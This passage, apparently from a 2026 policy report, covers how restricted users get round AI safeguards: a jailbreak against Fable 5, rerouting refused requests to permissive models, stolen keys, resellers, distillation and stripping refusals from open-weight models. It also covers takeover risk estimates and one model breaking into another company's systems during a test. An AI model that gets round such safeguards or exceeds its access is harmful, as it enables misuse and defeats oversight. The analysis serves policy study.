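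The way Fable 5 worked suggests that the suspension changed almost nothing for someone who could not get past its safeguards. That person had no access to its hacking abilities, and blocked requests already went to an older model that stayed on sale throughout. Someone who knew only Amazon's technique lost results that at least eight other models could give. Only a person with a much stronger jailbreak, or with stolen access to Mythos 5, would have lost a real advantage, and there is no public evidence that such a person existed.

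Defenders lost more, because the suspension cut off Glasswing's partners, including companies in allied countries, and the US National Security Agency, which had been using the latest Mythos model. Only American organisations were in the first group to regain access. They were cut off for two weeks and some of the others for longer, but this was too short a time for anyone to measure the effect on their software's security.

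### A new classifier and a severity scale

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. The company reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic.

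Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much these promises influenced the decision. In his announcement, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but he did not say which risks had changed.

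The new classifier protects very little by Anthropic's own test. Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, is one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, so a person could get that result from it or from an open-weight model. The burden falls on legitimate users, and Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine programming and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to work with whatever Fable 5 allows. The classifier might still be justified if it also stops related techniques that go further, but the 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported.

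Anthropic's proposal for handling the next dispute may matter more. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return adds up scores on four criteria:

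| Criterion | What it measures | When it scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
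| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Only a trusted reporter knows it |

Capability gain is scored first because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example when a jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, Amazon's finding would score zero and need no urgent response.

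The draft illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at the time, when nothing else could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

The draft turns marginal risk into a procedure, which has the same weakness. A jailbreak that would have been alarming in spring may score zero by autumn because other models have caught up, and an open-weight release raises the baseline permanently. The draft also lets reviewers judge which tools are "comparable", and so whether to count a closed model that would refuse the same request.

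Someone also has to run the comparison quickly and on the exact task. In June the only published comparison came from Anthropic, whose own model was at stake, more than two weeks after the order. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would have given Amazon's finding no weight. Having Amazon and other competitors help write the scale reduces this conflict of interest, and testing by CAISI or AISI would reduce it further.

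Even an agreed scale would not have settled the government's main worry, because it grades only jailbreaks that someone has already found. Officials feared what others might find next in a model they considered uniquely dangerous. To assess that risk, they would need a separate estimate of how hard the safeguards are to break on the most harmful tasks. The department still has the power it used in June, and Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

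## Where banned users go: false accounts, resellers and other models

The usage figures from the Fable 5 suspension could not show what attackers did. The most direct evidence about them comes from AI companies' reports on the accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had shut down since February 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added more cases. The most detailed source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and contains 36 case studies of people misusing Claude and seven of Chinese laboratories copying it.

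The table lists groups for which Anthropic or OpenAI reported how the group got access or what other models it used. The first eight rows come from Anthropic and the last three from OpenAI.

| Group | What it was doing | Models | False accounts, resellers or stolen access | Use of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | Data theft and extortion | Claude | Keys stolen from victims | None reported |
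| Russian-speaking thief | Data theft, then attacks on AI companies | Claude and others | Stolen keys | Stole keys for several providers |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Hacking European political parties | Claude and others | A month on stolen keys | Several models side by side |
| Platform for virologists | Help with risky virus research | Claude and a competitor's model | Resellers; back within days of a ban | Sent refused requests to the competitor |
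| Bird flu researcher | Planning risky experiments | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Disguised location | Used weaker Claude models |
| Dating-app studio | Fake romantic partners | Claude and others | Resellers | A different model for each job |
| Fake-news producer in Bangladesh | Invented political stories | Claude, probably an image model | 29 accounts | Images probably made elsewhere |
| Consultant in Mali | Building a phone surveillance system | Claude and local models | None reported | Finished system runs on local models |
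| User linked to Chinese police | Smear campaign against a Japanese politician | ChatGPT; DeepSeek and Qwen in related work | None reported | Campaign went ahead after a refusal |
| Operator of "A2Z" | Covert political influence | ChatGPT and Claude | None reported | Appeared on both services |
| Russian "Stop News" network | Covert political influence | ChatGPT and probably a video model | Returned after an earlier shutdown | Wrote prompts for other models |

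Among Anthropic's 36 cases, three groups used stolen keys and three went through resellers. Anthropic describes only the virology platform as returning after a ban. In two cases, the virology platform and the bird flu researcher, users switched models because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. At least four groups used other models alongside Claude with no sign that a refusal was the reason. These are minimum counts, because the company did not record the same details for every group.

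### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Businesses sometimes leave their keys exposed in published software, and criminals collect them. Brokers pass the keys to resellers, who sell cheap access and replace each key when it stops working.

Stolen access is attractive even to people who haven't been banned, because the victim pays for the computing and the attacker's activity appears under the victim's name. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys while breaking into companies, and one of them used a stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks. Anthropic does not describe this as a response to losing an account, so the case is evidence that diversion is easy, but not that bans cause it.

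The case of the Russian-speaking thief is a better test, because the thief wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The thief attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model, all of which failed. Withholding the model therefore worked against one determined criminal, but it does not always work, since unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview in April.

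Resellers also serve people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, including China, Russia and Iran. One reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. According to Google, attackers use intermediaries and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to the best paid models.

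Buyers in this market cannot be sure what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude, but it sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Customers seeking diverted access to a restricted model had unknowingly bought a substitute.

### What people did after a refusal

The virology platform combined diversion and substitution. It served dozens of life scientists, some with military ties, in countries where Claude is not on sale. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators then found that the platform's developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

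Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks the developers were using new subscriptions under new identities. The classifier stopped Claude from doing the most sensitive work, but the developers extended the system to send biology requests to more permissive models, while Claude continued to help edit the research. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm.

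The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the topic. Anthropic judged that these weaker substitutes gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. If the researcher wasn't also using another company's model, the safeguards substantially reduced what AI contributed, but Anthropic could not see whether that was the case.

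OpenAI's best-documented refusal involved a user linked to Chinese police. In mid-October 2025, this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had not stopped it. The wider programme employed hundreds of people and ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. OpenAI does not know whether the staff or one of those models wrote the plan, so the case does not prove that another model replaced ChatGPT.

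The campaign had little effect anyway, as most of its posts drew no reaction. In a separate Russian operation, six X accounts each posted a message from the same batch of ChatGPT output. One message got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, apparently because the accounts had different numbers of followers. Model quality matters so little for short political posts that almost any model is an adequate substitute.

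People do not always use the substitute, however. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that disguised their location to produce comments and cartoons with ChatGPT. Chinese models could have done this work, and OpenAI could not tell why the groups had avoided them. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) found that other users typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. Such users may lose only some convenience when one company bans them.

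### Why companies see false accounts but not other models

The developer of a closed model has sign-up details, payment records and often the conversations, so it can compare a new account with a banned one and notice that the same person is back. Anthropic was able to connect 29 accounts to a single fake-news producer in this way.

If a banned user moves to a rival's closed model, only the rival has records of that use. The companies find out about such moves when they share information. In a 2025 Anthropic report, OpenAI recognised the operator of "A2Z", a network it had shut down in 2024. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether the operator moved to Claude after the ban or had been using both. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found that its own service had been used for a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

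If a person downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no company has records of that use. The known cases came to light because the people involved still used a closed model for something else. The consultant in Mali had Claude write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's development work on Claude, but the surveillance system kept running. A Chinese defence researcher likewise used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a privately run model. Someone who stopped using closed models would not appear in these reports.

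The reports are also a biased sample, because companies can describe only the people they caught, and they choose the most striking cases. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). A separate Anthropic study examined 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

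Readers cannot work out from these reports how many banned users gave up. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people for attempted misuse, and 100 of them each open a new account. If the company catches half of those accounts, it reports 50 returning users, whether 800 of the other 900 people gave up and 100 moved to an open-weight model, or all 900 moved.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. Strong safeguards and vetting may have kept attackers on weaker models, but Fable 5 was also on sale for only about nine weeks of the period. Because it passed blocked hacking requests to an older model, some attempts on it may have looked like misuse of that model.

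### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a problem for restrictions when a competitor uses false accounts to collect a closed model's outputs without permission. If the competitor then publishes the weights of its copy, this diversion gives anyone a substitute for the original model, and the original's safeguards do not carry over.

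Anthropic attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages are calculated from the totals, treating Alibaba and Moonshot as active for the whole three months.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | False accounts identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
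| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two laboratories relied on the resale market. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Large buyers of diverted access can evidently keep spare accounts.

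Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance, but Claude was doing the analysis. Some users who appeared to have switched to a Chinese model were therefore using the restricted American one.

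The Zhipu case bears most directly on hacking ability. While preparing GLM-5.3, which became the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu's researchers tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems. They gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, but they got similar material from another American company's leading model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models because they judged their safeguards to be weaker than Fable's. Anthropic also counted hundreds of thousands of exchanges in June in which Zhipu processed reasoning from Opus 4.8. This lends some support to the earlier suspicion that GLM-5.2 had learned from Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 came out on June 13, so some or all of this material may have arrived too late.

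Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so limiting those models to vetted users seems to have protected them better than Fable's safeguards protected Fable.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a narrower accusation on the US government's side, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia chips covered by export controls. Anthropic's figures support the claim that Moonshot copied Claude on a large scale, but the campaigns Anthropic attributes to the Chinese laboratories mostly targeted the Opus models. Fable 5 had also been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so Fable's outputs could have helped only in the last stage of training, unless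 Moonshot had earlier access.

Neither The Decoder's article nor Anthropic's report includes a reply from Moonshot. Anthropic competes with all seven laboratories and has not published the evidence that would let outsiders check its attributions. But Google reported similar activity in February 2026, describing a rise in attempts to copy its models through ordinary paid access (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026; IT Brief New Zealand, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, 2026).

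Sources differ on how much dangerous ability a model gains from distillation, or training on another model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at writing exploits than on general tests. Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would see few examples. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation could pass on dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the collected answers contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. Both accounts could be right if general reasoning gives a distilled model some hacking ability but the hardest exploits need specific training. Kimi K3's results fit that explanation, but it is also possible that Moonshot did not train the model much for hacking.

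## Deciding whether to publish model weights, from GPT-2 to 2026

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so the decision to publish is the last chance to control the model. OpenAI faced that decision in 2019 with GPT-2, which could do very little by today's standards, and again in 2025 with a much stronger model. In 2026 the question reached Congress.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this *staged release*. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the pauses left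 time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. Within days, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Other developers released still larger models that autumn. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, because it wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

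OpenAI said its nine-month staged release of GPT-2 led to research and set a precedent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to publish a large model of its own, and the developers of Grover, a similar text generator, held back their larger versions. Four outside institutions studied GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its texts out of 10, and the average score rose from 6.07 for the May version to 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI was more willing to publish the full model because the last increase was so small. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

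The delay did not produce a working defence. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but it thought a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written posts. The detector would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms.

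OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse by November, perhaps because GPT-2 was not useful enough to misuse. The copy published in August caused no known harm either. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped develop Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

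### gpt-oss in 2025

OpenAI did not publish another open language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. By then, people routinely removed the safeguards from open-weight models, so testing whether the model refused harmful requests would have been of little use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to find out what the model could do in the hands of the most dangerous users.

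OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, it trained gpt-oss until the model almost never refused, without reducing its general ability, and trained it further on biology and hacking. It compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3.

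OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | About level |
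| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Above |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better | Below |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

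The hacking results were weaker. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking-competition puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but doing so on a live system would attract attention. Most failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach, which more training in hacking did little to correct.

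In its documentation for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI based the release decision on whether an attacker could train the model to the High capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It answered no to both. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a little biological capability, but judged the marginal risk small.

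OpenAI did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. It may also have underestimated gpt-oss's abilities, because its training data were limited and its tools were simple. For example, the hacking puzzles included no unknown flaws in real software.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement, but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. The main one it did not adopt was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either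 model came to the High threshold.

Later events supported OpenAI's assumptions about attackers and substitutes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Keeping gpt-oss private would have delayed access to that level of ability by a few weeks at most.

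OpenAI had also tried a precaution that users could not simply switch off, roughly halving the amount of some biology data in the model's training. This made no visible difference, as gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the reduction. Removing hazardous material altogether may work better. Tse and colleagues cite later studies in which models trained without it resisted harmful retraining much better than models with safeguards added afterwards. Users can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

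### The rising baseline

The argument for deciding by marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own model, so withholding it protects nobody if an equal one can already be downloaded. Tse and colleagues would therefore require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed models, and lighter checks for one well behind them.

The main objection, already familiar from the *International AI Safety Report*, is that the comparison moves with every release. Suppose that R₀ is the risk before a series of releases, and that each developer may publish if its model adds no more than a small amount ε to the risk from what is already available. After n releases, the total can reach

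R<sub>n</sub> = R₀ + nε

In an invented example, the yearly risk of some disaster starts at 2% and each release may add one percentage point, so ten releases can raise it to 12%. Every developer has passed the test, and none can be blamed for more than one point. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach the High level or beyond without any clear jump. Özcan and colleagues criticise the gpt-oss decision on this ground, calling the comparison "a moving target" that OpenAI set without outside oversight.

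A ceiling on total risk would stop the rise. If nobody may publish a model that takes the total above 6%, the first four releases in the example pass and the fifth fails. The fifth developer will find this unfair, because its model adds no more risk than each of the others did. The ceiling also works only if every developer respects it. Once one developer pushes the total past 6%, the others achieve nothing by withholding an equal model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

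Developers also have to decide which models belong in the baseline. OpenAI used o3 to estimate what an attacker could get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. This is a cautious estimate of an attacker's options, but it makes a new open-weight model appear to add less risk, because most people cannot reliably bypass those safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* warns that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead because shared baselines are hard to establish.

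Some companies apply the same reasoning to closed models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High level or above without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of the same period had a similar exception, under which the company would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

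These conditions are weakest when the rival's model is open-weight. Users can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed model is stronger. Two conditions remain. OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not rise much, which is the marginal-risk test again, and it must announce the change publicly, which at least lets others object.

### How dangerous must a model be?

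Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to quantify the decision in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He considered models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out this ability in its closed model Claude Opus 4.

Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of such a model would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, which averages over a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or deadlier pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life,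 he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the economic benefits of open weights were that large.

He still concluded that people worried about AI should not campaign against publishing at this level. His greatest fear was that extremely powerful AI systems would later escape human control, and he thought open weights reduce that risk by helping outside researchers study models and showing the public what AI can do. He estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and the expected deaths from that and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

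The argument depends on those figures. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open weights need to reduce that expected toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of 100,000 deaths. An equally small increase would instead add another 100,000 expected deaths, and Greenblatt notes that this could happen because open weights also help outsiders make AI more powerful. Nobody can measure an effect that small. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the large DeepSeek models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which reach dangerous levels of capability later.

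Greenblatt was clearer about when publishing becomes harmful. He named models that can speed up AI research considerably, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, and models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Models that greatly help in developing new biological weapons would probably qualify too. AI that speeds up AI research has become a practical concern. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

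For biology, he also recommended a safeguard outside the model, having companies that make DNA to order check their customers and orders. He thought this could remove most of the risk from amateurs.

The argument against restriction is that it moves people to places with less oversight. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, unapproved use will rise, dependence on foreign cloud companies will grow, and users will shift to providers outside Western rules. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation that cannot download a model has to send its data abroad to use one.

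Gomes has less evidence that misuse would move to other models. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but most such employees are presumably trying to do ordinary work. The virology platform that sent refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model is a better example of what he fears, although it did so without any government restriction.

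AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that governments should allow powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The argument rests partly on the claim that the best models gave people with harmful aims only negligible advantages, which is now out of date for hacking, given Mythos Preview's exploit results. The article accepts a duty to have models tested by outsiders before release, which most advocates of restriction also want.

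### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought the dispute over open weights to Washington, where some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, dozens of companies published a letter against restricting open weights. Microsoft organised it, and Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories.

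Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Its signatories accept that open weights carry risks, but think that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while supporting targeted legal action against unlawful copying. The letter does not specify a level of ability at which a developer should keep its weights private.

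Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the full statement, which Anthropic published, he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

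Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, a danger that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He therefore wants tighter limits on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation. To reduce misuse, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

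He disagrees with the letter mainly about defence. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, whereas software defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Both sides have a commercial interest in their position, since Anthropic sells closed models and many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open ones.

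Neither side defended the existing arrangement, in which open-weight models seemed to escape government checks altogether. In August, MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently did not cover them. His example was Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, so that version would apparently have needed no review.

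### Bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government power over releases. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have required large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan later revised it. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), compares the revised bill with two others. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones:

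- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act** would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

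An approval requirement would suit open-weight models better than a power to withdraw them, because a regulator can refuse permission before the weights are public. None of the three was law in early December.

An older bill, Senator Josh Hawley's S.321, targets Chinese models directly. Introduced in January 2025, it would prohibit importing AI technology made in China, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills.

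### What would reach Chinese open-weight models

| Measure | Status | Effect on Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| American companies' safety policies | In use | None |
| Voluntary US safety review | In use by August 2026 | Apparently none |
| Blocking power in the three bills | Proposed | Could keep a model off American websites and cloud services |
| Hawley's import ban | Proposed | Would bar American users |
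| Amodei's mandatory testing | Proposed | Would need China's agreement |
| Tse and colleagues' release framework | Published in November 2026 | Would hold back dangerous models if Chinese developers followed it |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since November 19, 2026 | Slows the training of new models |

No American law can stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights on a Chinese website, so critics of a ban conclude that it would affect only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy disagrees, because most people download models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey US law. A ban would therefore make a model harder to use, especially a large one that few people can run at home. It would not remove existing copies or apply to servers abroad, so MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

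Chinese developers can decide not to publish model weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped write, recommends staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk and no release for those that cross a "red line". It is not legally binding, and Z.ai's competitors need not follow it.

The chip rule acts earlier, by restricting the computing power that developers need to make a substitute. American export controls already limited which chips companies could ship to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the new rule was meant to stop companies getting around the controls this way (BIS, 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim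 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule cannot affect Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or any other model whose weights are already public, but it would affect the next generation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

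That could increase the average capability lag. If a developer releases an open-weight model every T months, and each is L months behind the best closed model at release, the lag grows to L + T months just before the next release and averages L + T/2. With L at five months, lengthening T from six months to twelve raises the average from eight months to eleven. Other Chinese developers would release models in between, so the real increase would be smaller unless the rule slowed them all.

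Chinese developers can also look for substitutes for the chips. Researchers whom Gomes cites expected that companies cut off from the chips would smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or use larger numbers of weaker ones. The new rule restricts renting. Smuggling is harder to stop, and the US Justice Department has broken up one network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

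## What the chemical and AI cases share and where they differ

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies covering 37 government interventions to restrict drug-making chemicals, and judged 14 of the interventions effective and 23 ineffective. AI restrictions are too few and too recent for a similar count, so the chemical record is the best guide available, at least where the two fields resemble each other.

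### What the 2025 review can support

Giommoni and colleagues searched 13 databases up to February 2024 and found 11,289 results. They kept only studies that measured drug supply, use or harm in numbers and could separate the effect of a control from an existing trend. A time series, for instance, needed a clear start date and at least three observations on each side of it.

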